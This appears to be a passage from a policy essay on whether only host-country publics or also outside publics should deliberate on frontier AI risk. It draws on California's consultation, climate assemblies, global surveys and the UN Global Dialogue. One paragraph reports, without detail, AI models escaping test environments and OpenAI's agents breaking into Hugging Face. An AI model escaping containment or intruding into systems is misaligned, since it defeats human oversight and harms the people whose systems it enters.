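California has come closest to accepting a duty to respond. On 7 May 2026 it opened Engaged California, a state programme for online deliberation, to all residents for the first time. It asked them how AI was affecting their work and the economy, and what the state should do about it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Anyone could join the first phase. For the second, the state planned to select a smaller group that reflected the California workforce to take part in live discussions.

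Two weeks after the launch, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI and jobs. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) quotes its instruction that departments and agencies "shall incorporate, to the extent practicable, the findings". The word "shall" makes this a command, which is unusual in public consultation, but "to the extent practicable" lets each agency judge how much of it to obey. Because the order is not a statute, Newsom's successor could withdraw it after he leaves office in January 2027.

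The results came out on 13 October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the most popular demands were for AI companies to be held accountable for the damage they do, for rules on safe uses of AI, and for limits on the harm that AI's use of resources does to residents and the environment. One participant wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box". The state had asked mainly about work, but residents responded with demands about liability and safety. Much the same happened in Britain, where Ipsos asked about skills and people talked about control.

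It is difficult to show that these findings have changed anything yet. On 30 September, two weeks before the report came out, Newsom signed several laws on AI at work, including a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. California legislators normally introduce bills by February, which was before the programme opened. At most, early findings could have made him a little more willing to sign.

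On 18 November the state published an 85-page plan that addresses frontier risk. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the plan would let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The Government Operations Agency, which also helps to run Engaged California, wrote the plan after consulting the state's emergency office and four experts, including Rob Reich, the critic of the Gates Foundation's work in Botswana. The residents' wish for safety rules is consistent with the plan, but it is much too general to have produced a cap on recursive self-improvement.

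The governor's office linked the plan to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. Newsom had commissioned it in September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He presented it in Washington as a template for the country and said anxiety about AI was "at 12 out of 10". The Los Angeles Times describes him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028.

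This is the best evidence so far that a host public can influence its government on frontier AI. A politician who may soon need votes saw that people were frightened and offered them stricter rules. Frightened people in Kenya can't influence him in this way because they can't vote for him. But the evidence is about elections and public mood, and deliberation seems to have had little to do with the outcome. The plan also has no force until the legislature or an agency acts on it.

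### Official consultations in three countries

Governments ask for written comments more often than they convene mini-publics. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how the United States, Australia and Colombia sought comments on AI. It examines whom each government reached, what it told people beforehand, and whether it could show that the comments had made a difference.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
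|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open release of powerful models' weights | Safe and responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Comment period | February to March 2024 | June to August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Share from individuals or the largest group | 74% individuals | 36% individuals | 57.5% academics |
| What the government did with them | Gave no account of how they shaped its report | Published a reply and set up a temporary expert group | Issued the final roadmap six days later, with the same structure |

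The American consultation is the closest of the three to frontier risk, because it concerned whether companies should let anyone download models that could help people cause serious harm. Officials posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and many people answered only a few of them. Many of the anonymous commenters argued strongly for open release. In July 2024 the agency advised against restricting it for the time being. This doesn't show that the comments influenced the agency, because large companies and some of its own officials also wanted open release, and it never explained what part the comments had played.

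Aaronson and Moreno scored each government on a scale that public participation professionals use, which runs from informing people to letting them decide. All three governments informed the public, consulted it and acknowledged what it said, but the researchers judged none of them responsive. This is a little hard on Australia. Its government held town halls and roundtables as well as taking written comments, and it named particular submissions when it explained why it was setting up the expert group. But the group was temporary and stopped work in September 2024. By contrast, the government promised a regulator only two months after learning of the Medicare breach.

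Of the three countries compared, only the United States hosts frontier developers. If hosting made a government more attentive to its public on AI, the United States should have done better than the other two, but it did slightly worse than Australia. Three consultations on different subjects are weak evidence for any general claim, and people who write in to a government website are not a mini-public. Aaronson and Moreno observe that most respondents already follow policy closely and know how to influence it. A citizens' assembly selects its members by lot to avoid this problem. The American failure is therefore a reason to try a better method, though it doesn't show whether officials would listen to the results.

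Low expectations may also make people less willing to take part. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD study in which only 32% of people across OECD countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### Consultation in China

China's government also asks for public comment on AI rules, and sometimes changes the text considerably afterwards. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI and gave people a month to respond. Chinese companies and legal scholars criticised the draft as too strict. The final rules, issued that July, were looser. The draft had covered research and development, but the final version exempted models that companies don't offer to the public.

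The consultation, or the lobbying around it, may therefore have reduced the state's formal power over the stage at which loss of control could begin. We don't know whether ordinary citizens asked for this, because the regulator did not publish the comments. Companies had the most to gain from it and the best access to officials. A defender of confinement who cites China as a government that listens would need to show that it listened to the public and not only to industry.

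The best-known Chinese mini-publics took place in Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province. In 2005 its officials had a list of 30 building projects and far too little money for all of them. They worked with James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, and the political scientist Baogang He to bring together about 235 randomly chosen residents. The residents deliberated and ranked the projects, giving high priority to sewage treatment. The local people's congress then adopted their top twelve projects, and in later rounds officials let residents examine the township's whole budget.

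This is more uptake than any British or American exercise on AI achieved, even though the residents could not vote the township's party secretary out of office. Baogang He and Mark Warren explain how that is possible in *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011). They distinguish deliberation, in which people influence one another by giving reasons, from democracy, in which people have power over the decision. A ruling party can allow deliberation without democracy. Doing so helps it learn what people want, settle disputes that might otherwise turn into protests, and get more willing compliance. He and Warren thought the practice could either strengthen the Party's rule or gradually lead to democratic reform.

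The argument from accountability doesn't hold in China in its usual form. Officials in Zeguo answered to their superiors, not to voters, and acted on the results because doing so was useful to them. A defender can argue instead that governments listen to their own citizens when they need those citizens' cooperation or don't know what they want. This explains Zeguo well, since officials had no strong preference between a road and a sewage plant, and residents knew which one they needed.

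Frontier AI is different on both counts. China's national leaders see it as a matter of economic and military strength and already have firm views on it. They also control what the public may deliberate on. Without the Party's permission, nobody can hold an independent assembly in Beijing on whether DeepSeek should stop training larger models. Members of such an assembly would have to wonder what might happen to them if they said yes. Even if the leadership allowed one, outsiders would struggle to tell whether its conclusions were the members' own.

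Organisers who want to consult the American, Chinese and British publics may therefore be unable to consult the Chinese public freely. That weakens one practical advantage of confining deliberation to these three countries, which is that three are easier to organise than many. China is also the country whose agreement American officials most want before they accept limits of their own.

### Better national deliberation, or wider deliberation

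The poor record of national dialogues on AI counts less heavily against the confinement view than it may seem, because nearly every exercise lacked something that earlier successes had. The British Columbia assembly was promised a referendum, and the Texas utilities were legally required to consult their customers. On AI, nobody was obliged to read the Stanford participants' results, the People's Panel had eleven members and no official standing, and the British government's dialogue was about skills. A defender of confinement can say that host governments haven't ignored a serious national deliberation on frontier risk, because none has been held.

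Weak uptake at home also doesn't show that a global assembly would do better. The same things could go wrong with a wider body, and an assembly that includes Kenyans and Indians might find it even harder to get attention in Congress, since a senator who ignores a report by her own constituents may not read one by people she doesn't represent. The sensible response could be to repair national processes first, by having legislatures convene them, putting the real question to participants, and setting a date for a public reply.

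This defence weakens the argument for confinement, which began from the claim that host governments answer to their own publics. On frontier risk, the argument now rests on a prediction that they would do so if someone designed the process properly, and supporters of a mixed or global assembly can make the same kind of prediction about theirs. The prediction about host governments may still be safer, because politicians who break a promise to voters can lose their votes. But the cases from British Columbia and Texas suggest that a binding promise made in advance is the main reason governments respond to a panel. If so, the panel's membership matters less, since a legislature could make the same promise to a panel with foreign members.

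California would be a good place to test whether a government takes a panel with foreign members as seriously as a panel of residents. The November plan would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, and the legislature could ask a panel of residents whether the state should have that power and how to use it. A second panel, with half its members from other countries, could consider the same question and hear the same witnesses. The governor would have to reply to both in writing. If the replies were equally serious, defenders of confinement would lose much of their practical case. If the governor answered the residents carefully but sent the mixed panel a form letter, those defenders would have their first direct evidence.

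## Whether host-country publics put their own priorities first

If a host government acted on its citizens' advice, people abroad would benefit only if those citizens cared about them and understood what they wanted. Supporters of the inclusion view doubt both. They argue that asking host publics alone would entrench the priorities of the countries that create the risk. In their view, a few countries would write the first rules to suit themselves, and everyone else would have to accept them.

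### Governed by other people's rules

In July 2026 the organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance wrote in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that countries with advanced AI sectors had done most to shape the rules, while those most exposed to the consequences "have had the least say in how those frameworks are designed". They gave no measure of exposure. Loss of control over AI would endanger everyone, so their claim fits lesser harms better. A poor country, for example, has fewer specialists to secure its hospitals' computers and less money to support workers who lose their jobs.

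Png (2022) makes the case at greater length in *At the Tensions of South and North*. She cites a count in which Europe and North America accounted for 58% of work on AI policy frameworks and Africa for 1.4%. She argues that inviting more people from the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, would not be enough. She describes a "paradox of participation", in which an institution includes a wider range of people while the same few keep control of the money, the agenda and the decisions. This problem could also arise in a mixed assembly, where twenty Kenyans on a panel of 150 would change little if an American organiser had already chosen the question and the witnesses.

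Civil society groups have said much the same about the international AI summits. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, draws on meetings with more than 500 participants. It concludes that Northern companies and governments captured the summits from Bletchley to Paris, and that civil society groups, particularly those from the South, played a "largely symbolic" role.

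Some critics object to the exclusion itself, even if the resulting rules are good. The essay *New Global Governance Window* calls it a form of "unfreedom" to live under AI systems and regulations that you had little or no part in making. This objection is close to Gray's idea of usurpation, and it would remain however generous host publics were. Evidence about how host publics treat outsiders could, however, strengthen or weaken the separate complaint about outcomes.

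### How a few countries' priorities spread

A national panel could favour its own country without any member being selfish, because much depends on the question its organisers choose. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that most work on governing catastrophic AI risk assumes that countries in the Global South can play only a marginal part, although India, Singapore and some coalitions could matter a good deal. An organiser who shares that assumption will ask Americans what safeguards their companies need, but probably not what the United States would owe other countries if those safeguards failed. Speakers at the meetings described in the Global Network Initiative's *Mapping Faultlines* distinguished between taking part in a discussion and setting its agenda.

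Host-country priorities can also enter through the choice of witnesses. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. Of the 211 specialists whose region is listed, 91 were from North America, 76 from Europe and two from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people. An organiser who drew witnesses at random from that group would get about one from Africa in every hundred.

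But experts' nationality does not determine their opinions. The panel ranked the concentration of power among the five most severe risks. It also estimated a greater than 10% chance that inequality and unemployment would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. The panel was mostly Northern, yet it recognized both of these concerns, which people in poorer countries have often raised.

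The study's design is a better example of how a country's interests can be overlooked. The experts judged how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, but they were not asked to compare countries. The category of "affected stakeholders" therefore includes clerks in both Ohio and Nairobi. A purely financial loss counted as catastrophic from $100 billion, which is less than half a per cent of annual US output but most of Kenya's. A disaster could also count as catastrophic on other grounds, such as killing more than a million people, but a loss that ruined Kenya might not qualify on financial grounds alone.

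Png's main concern is who decides what counts as harm. Her list of neglected harms includes low pay and poor conditions for the workers who label training data, damage from mining the minerals in computer hardware, and companies' habit of testing products on people with little legal protection. Her example of such testing is Cambridge Analytica, which used its election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies. Most of these harms are not catastrophic, so a panel on frontier risk could reasonably leave them to others. Testing on poorly protected people is an exception, because if American law made developers prove a model safe before releasing it at home, they might release it first in a country without such a law.

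Early rules can also become the default in other countries. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) includes a complaint that governments copy AI policies from other jurisdictions in forms that don't suit the aims and constraints of developing countries. A legislature with no AI specialists has good reason to borrow a statute, and a company that has built its reporting system around Californian law will lobby other governments to require the same reports. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its threshold of 10^26 operations could end up in the laws of countries that had no part in choosing it. Borrowing can also help a country that could never have written its own law, because it gets one that companies already know how to obey.

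Defaults can spread through the models themselves. The Americans who took part in Anthropic's 2023 exercise voted on one another's proposed principles, and the company trained a model on those with the widest support. Landemore reports that this model gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic measured this with a test built around stereotypes familiar in the United States, so the result is not evidence that the model treated castes in India or ethnic groups in Kenya any better. A company that used such principles in a product would be applying American choices wherever people use it. Anthropic has not done this. Landemore notes that a small internal team, with help from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, so Claude's principles come from an even narrower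 group than a national sample.

### A project that pays only for its hosts

Host publics could gain from an AI project that harms the world overall, so whether they reject it may depend on how much they care about outsiders. The United States, China and the United Kingdom hold about 22% of the world's population. Suppose a project would bring their people 30 units of benefit and everyone else 10. It also carries an expected loss (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability) of 100 units, spread across the world by population. The three host publics would gain 30 and bear 22 of the loss, for a net gain of 8, while the world as a whole would have a net loss of 60.

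Now suppose the hosts count each unit abroad as a fraction *w* of a unit at home. They then count a gain of 30 + 10*w* and a loss of 22 + 78*w*, so they refuse the project if *w* exceeds 8/68, or about 0.12. This is a low threshold, equivalent to giving eight or nine foreigners together the same weight as one compatriot.

If the expected loss were 200, the hosts' share would be 44, and they would refuse even if they cared nothing for anyone abroad. The more weight they give outsiders, the smaller the loss at which they refuse:

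| Weight on outsiders (*w*) | Expected loss above which hosts refuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 |
| 0.12 | 99 |
| 0.25 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 57 |
| 1 | 40 |

Entirely selfish hosts would therefore accept about 3.4 times as much risk as hosts who counted everyone equally. If the expected loss is between 40 and 136, whether hosts accept the risk depends on how much they care about outsiders. Above 136, even entirely selfish hosts would reject it.

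The hosts' self-interest does not always protect outsiders, even from extinction, because hosts may still gain at the world's expense if the probability is low enough. If people value avoiding extinction at 100,000 units, a one in 500 chance of it is an expected loss of 200 units, and a one in 1,000 chance is an expected loss of 100. Selfish hosts whose expected gain falls between those two figures would refuse the first risk and accept the second.

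The room for national preference to change the decision is narrow compared with how far experts disagree about the odds. At Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, the expected loss would be at least 10,000 units, and no public would accept the project for 30 units of benefit. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is a tenth of a unit, and nearly anyone would accept it. So when the risk is extinction, a panel's beliefs about the odds will usually matter more than its sympathy for foreigners. This favours confinement, provided the panel hears a fair range of experts.

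The case for confinement is weaker for lesser risks, because their harm need not be spread in proportion to population. Suppose the whole loss of 100 fell on outsiders, as it might if a product put call-centre workers in the Philippines out of work. The host publics would refuse the risk only if *w* exceeded a third, and self-interest alone would never lead them to refuse it, however large the loss.

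The exclusive reading requires separate national panels, which would also do worse than a joint one. Americans are about 4% of humanity. If they received 20 of the 30 units that go to the host states, an American panel would need a *w* of about 0.21 to refuse the original project. Self-interest alone would lead it to refuse only if the expected loss exceeded 500.

### How far publics differ

Caring about outsiders is not enough if you misjudge what they want. Cross-national surveys give some idea of how often an American panel would misjudge it. In the first half of 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 37 countries about AI. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 richer countries with 18 middle-income ones, drawing on 41,113 interviews outside the United States and two American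 surveys of 5,119 and 3,488 adults. These are the median national results:

| | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs within 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
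| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |

People in poorer countries worry less about AI taking jobs, but they are hardly more excited about AI, and many have no opinion yet. In Bangladesh, 4% of adults have heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53% in Singapore, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI, and how is* (2026). If Bangladeshis who knew more about AI would worry as much as Americans do, the current gap in worry does little to predict what the two publics would conclude after several weekends of hearing evidence.

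Wealth explains only part of the variation in concern about AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. On that question, Brazilians were much closer to Americans than South Koreans were.

Other pollsters found more positive attitudes toward AI. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed in 2026, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), but worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew's and Gallup's results can both be right, because people may feel hopeful and alarmed at once. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found excitement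 and nervousness almost equally common worldwide, often in the same person.

Pew did not survey China, so its figures leave out the largest host public. The University of Melbourne and KPMG included China in a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Chinese respondents were far more trusting than Americans or Britons. On this measure, the main division splits the three host publics rather than separating them from the rest of the world. A joint panel of Americans, Chinese and Britons might therefore cover much of the world's range of opinion, though three separate panels would each cover only part of it.

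People differ more about who should make the rules. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries and found that a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covered a different set of 25 countries, where a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Medians of 48% and 60% distrusted the United States and China respectively. The two sets of countries are too different to show a trend. The answers are also weak evidence of views on regulation, because people mostly trust the powers they already like. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, against 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Still, many people outside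 the host states do not want to leave regulation to the United States or China.

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer in December 2025 to ask 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears about AI. Respondents in Africa, South and Central Asia and Latin America more often hoped to use it to start a business, while those in North America wanted help managing their lives. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Worries about governance were more common in North America (18%) than in East Asia (12%). Only 6.7% of all respondents mentioned existential risk.

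These interviews are a poor guide to what whole publics think. The respondents had chosen to use Claude and then to talk about it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Claude also classified the answers. About 23,000 respondents were from North America and about 2,000 were from Sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times North America's population. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. An entrepreneur in Lagos who pays for an AI model may also have more in common with an entrepreneur in Denver than with a farmer in a neighboring Nigerian state.

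The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the 2023 exercise, runs online Global Dialogues. In each round, about 1,000 people in some 70 countries answer open-ended questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. That is an average of about 14 people per country, too few to compare opinion in Kenya with opinion in India. The rounds are better for finding statements that people in many places accept.

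People in different countries may also agree more after they deliberate. Meta's 2023 Community Forum on generative AI brought together about 1,500 participants from the United States, Germany, Spain and Brazil. After deliberating, majorities in all four countries were willing to accept a chatbot that behaved like a human or drew on a user's earlier conversations, as long as users knew. According to Landemore, these forums also discussed cultural sensitivities and how long companies may keep data. Agreement on how chatbots should behave is weak evidence of agreement on how much danger to accept, and nobody seems to have compared deliberating publics on that second question.

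The surveys count against one common form of the entrenchment charge, in which reckless host publics impose danger on a cautious world. Americans are among the most worried people anywhere, and on this evidence an American panel might be more cautious than outsiders want. Self-interest could also make the hosts more cautious. Suppose a project would bring the three host publics 5 units and everyone else 60, with an expected loss of 40 worldwide. The hosts would gain 5 and bear 8.8 of the loss, so they would ban the project if they considered only themselves, although the world would gain 65 and lose 40. They would allow it only if *w* exceeded about 0.13.

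None of these surveys measures *w*, and the closest evidence from a host public is mixed. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that 51% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% expected it to narrow the gap. In the same survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22% thought it unimportant. Many Americans evidently see that other countries may lose from AI, but Pew did not ask what they would give up to prevent it.

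### How national assemblies have treated people abroad

Climate assemblies are the nearest parallel, because their members weigh domestic costs against benefits that go mostly to foreigners. Ireland has less than a thousandth of the world's people, so it receives almost none of the benefit of its own emission cuts. In 2017, 80% of the voting members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly said they would pay higher taxes on high-emission activities. The direct effect on Ireland's own climate would not have been enough to justify the tax.

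Their vote shows that ordinary citizens will accept a visible sacrifice for a mostly shared benefit after hearing the evidence, which is roughly what a panel would have to do if it recommended slowing down AI. The vote does not prove that they cared much about Bangladesh. They might have wanted cleaner air at home, or hoped that other countries would cut emissions in return. EU law also required Ireland to reduce its emissions, and missing the target would have cost money.

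The French and British assemblies worked to emissions targets that had already been set, so they could not decide how much their countries should do for others. The French members had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level, and the British members worked towards a net-zero target that was already law. They chose who at home would bear the burden. When the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK voted on the principles that should guide the transition, fairness within the UK came second, and considering Britain's impact abroad received fewer votes. The French convention did look abroad when it called for the EU's trade agreement with Canada to be renegotiated on environmental grounds. But both assemblies spent most of their time on homes, travel and food in their own countries, because that was what they had been asked to do.

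In early 2021, about 150 people chosen by lot were asked to discuss Germany's role in the world at an online assembly, with the president of the Bundestag as its patron. They wanted Germany to act as a fair partner and mediator, and German companies to answer for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. So a national mini-public can take foreigners' interests seriously when its organisers ask it to. The British People's Panel on AI did so without being asked, since its first recommendation was for a global governing body.

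The German members gave up little, at least visibly, by making these recommendations. A harder test would be whether a panel would give up a cancer drug or a thousand jobs in its own region to spare foreigners a small risk. The German case also shows that goodwill can fail to help the people it is meant for. Economists warned that companies might respond to a supply-chain law by buying less from poor countries, where checking suppliers is difficult. A garment worker in Dhaka could have told the assembly what losing those orders would mean. She might also have said that the checks were worth the risk, but the Germans could not have known her view without asking her or someone like her.

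These assemblies suggest that *w* is well above zero and depends heavily on the brief. A weight of 0.12 seems attainable. An organiser who wants a host public to consider outsiders' interests can include them in the question and call witnesses from abroad. Nobody has tested how much difference this makes, for example by giving one panel a domestic version of the question and an otherwise identical panel a global version.

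### Who speaks for an outside public

When critics charge that host publics are partial, defenders of confinement can fairly reply that the usual alternative is to let other governments speak for their people, and those governments have priorities of their own. The preparations for the UN dialogue produced some evidence of this. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first.

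The difference doesn't show that the governments were wrong. A country without specialists can't supervise AI however much its people want safety, and a minister who asks for training and data centres may be serving them well. But the governments probably rank priorities differently from their citizens, although the other groups were not the public either.

Png, who wants a much larger role for the South, acknowledges that the hopes of governments and citizens "often diverge". She gives the example of Kenya's national digital identity system. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took their government to court over it, arguing that it violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. A Kenyan official at a UN meeting on AI and identity might have presented that system as what Kenyans wanted.

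The extent to which people accept their government as their spokesman also varies widely. Pew Research Center found that about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with about four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. A Peruvian who distrusts both the US government and their own gains little when a diplomat represents Peru.

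The reply is a strong objection to a forum of governments but a much weaker one to the inclusion view, which asks for citizens to take part. If Kenya's ministers can't be relied on to speak for Kenyans, that is a reason to ask Kenyans directly. The same distrust applies to the US government, which wants to win a race that fewer than half of Americans consider very important.

Non-governmental groups are an imperfect substitute for the public. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue* reports that in March 2026 Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation, demanded that governments, large technology companies and wealthier regions not shape AI governance alone. It wanted civil society groups from the Global South to help set priorities and to receive funding to do so. Such groups know far more about local harms than a public panel in a host state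 does. But they are unelected and depend on donors, many of whom are in the host states.

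## Ways to give outside publics a voice before host governments

Ministers and advocacy groups represent people outside the host states imperfectly, so an alternative is to ask those people directly. Organisers first tried this on a global scale in 2021, for climate change. As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet held a global citizens' assembly on frontier AI risk, although several people have published plans for one or something similar.

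### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly brought together people chosen by lot from around the world for COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Mellier and Wilson (2023), who both helped to organise it, describe it in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* as an attempt to make up for some of the failings of the UN's climate summits. The Global Assembly's process plan records that 98 members joined 20 online sessions between 7 October and 18 December, supported by a team of more than 50 people. According to the evaluation report, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, members spent 68 hours hearing from experts, talking in small groups and meeting in plenary. Anyone else could run a community assembly with the same learning materials and a do-it-yourself toolkit.

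According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, a Knowledge and Wisdom Committee, rather than the members, chose the question of how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". The committee also prepared the information booklet. The members answered with a declaration of seven short statements. In one, they called for schools and governments to teach people about climate change, and in another, for support for poorer countries and people during the move to cleaner energy.

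The Global Assembly's timing was poor. According to its *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021), members approved an interim version on 30 October, after just over three weeks of meetings, and presented it to the summit on 1 November. They approved the final version on 18 December, five weeks after the summit ended.

Verhulst and Chwalisz find it hard to identify any concrete impact of the Global Assembly beyond a worthwhile experience for participants. Scholars who studied the assembly judge it more favorably but don't report much influence either. Elstub, Sanchez and Sari, in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*, note that early assessments found limited impact, partly because the event was so hard to run. Curato and Chalaye, in *Evaluation of the Global Assembly*, say that such assemblies need stronger links to policymaking institutions.

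The organisers' reply is mainly about feasibility. In *Where next for global climate deliberation* (Curato, Dryzek and colleagues, 2025), Mellier and Wilson join several scholars in calling the 2021 assembly a "proof of concept" and argue for giving its successors an institutional role. This concedes much of the criticism, since governments may still ignore an assembly that proves strangers from many countries can deliberate.

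The declaration was vague partly because the question specified neither a decision nor who had to make it, though Verhulst and Chwalisz blame global deliberation itself. France's climate convention, which had an emissions target to meet, was far more concrete. A global panel asked whether Congress should license large training runs would find it much harder to answer in generalities.

The organisers have since found an official partner. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, writes that they developed a later assembly, on climate and food, with the Brazilian government, which was hosting the COP30 summit. Its 100 members spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject and produced policy recommendations. Davies works for Connected by Data, the group behind Britain's People's Panel on AI, and he wants to use the same model for AI. But Wilson wrote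 after that assembly, "Whether governments listen now is up to them," and a summit's host doesn't control what the other governments do there.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

An assembly could try to influence the UN's forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs gave a lower count of 2,200 people from over 100 countries just after the meeting.

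Ordinary citizens had no obvious way to join the discussions. The UN asked interested organisations to nominate senior representatives. Even those who took part had few chances to speak directly with governments, as five civil society coalitions complain in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The coalitions also want the UN to help people from the Global South get visas.

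Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech about adopting AI, growing the economy and protecting liberty. Less than two weeks earlier, the United States had hosted its own summit on AI and chip supply chains, where 34 other countries joined it in a statement in favour of growth.

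China presents itself as a champion of international cooperation on AI but is also building a separate institution. Ten days after Geneva, 29 countries at a conference in Shanghai signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. Experts who discussed the summer's summits with Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and saw it as more about optics than clear commitments. The two main host states have thus each put more effort into a forum it leads than into the one where every country has a seat.

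The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, which binds nobody. The UN lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise but also has wide-ranging effects.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills hold many countries back.
- Governments should protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four is about what a developer may train. Some experts who spoke with Tanner and colleagues still saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance worldwide, though others found it abstract.

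A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has so far authorised no others, so anyone planning an assembly around the Dialogue can count on only one more meeting. More may follow, because the resolution, reproduced in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), states that the Dialogue will "initially" meet in Geneva and New York.

### A global panel that reports to host governments

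Any plan to include outside publics should reach an authority that can bind developers, let exposed people help write the recommendation or vote on it, and finish in time. The end of 2027 is a reasonable deadline because in that year Congress may pass a frontier law, California's legislature could give force to the state's November plan, and the UN Dialogue meets again.

An assembly could have the same kind of membership as the 2021 assembly but address its recommendation to a host government. The organiser would start with a decision that the government is about to make, such as whether California may cap recursive self-improvement, and ask the responsible official or committee to promise a written reply by a fixed date. The organiser would then draw the members by lot and brief them. The members would question developers, regulators and critics, and vote on a recommendation specific enough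 for the official or committee to adopt.

Connected by Data, the Iswe Foundation and a third group, Kiito, recommended something similar in 2024. They held a series of meetings with specialists in AI and in citizen participation, and published a paper on the options for global deliberation. Patel and Wilson list the paper's four proposed next steps:

1. Develop "institutional docking", which means agreeing in advance where an assembly's conclusions will enter an official process.
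2. Invest in deliberation at scale.
3. Create an infrastructure for learning.
4. Connect with movement building.

The first step is the one the 2021 assembly most lacked. Docking does not require the official process to be international, so a committee of Congress could serve as well as a UN summit. Patel and Wilson would probably disagree, because they believe power over AI lies at the global level and national regulation reacts to harm too late. But their examples of powerful companies are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Baidu and Tencent, which all answer to some national government. Computing power is also concentrated in two countries. Tanner and colleagues report a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

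An American senator might promise to answer a panel made up mostly of foreigners if she wanted other countries to cooperate. If no country can slow AI development alone, as the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" believe, an American government that wanted a slowdown would need to know which limits other publics would support, and a global panel could help it find out. A government that didn't want a slowdown would have little reason to make the promise. Chinese leaders, who don't let their own citizens deliberate freely on these questions, seem even less likely to make it.

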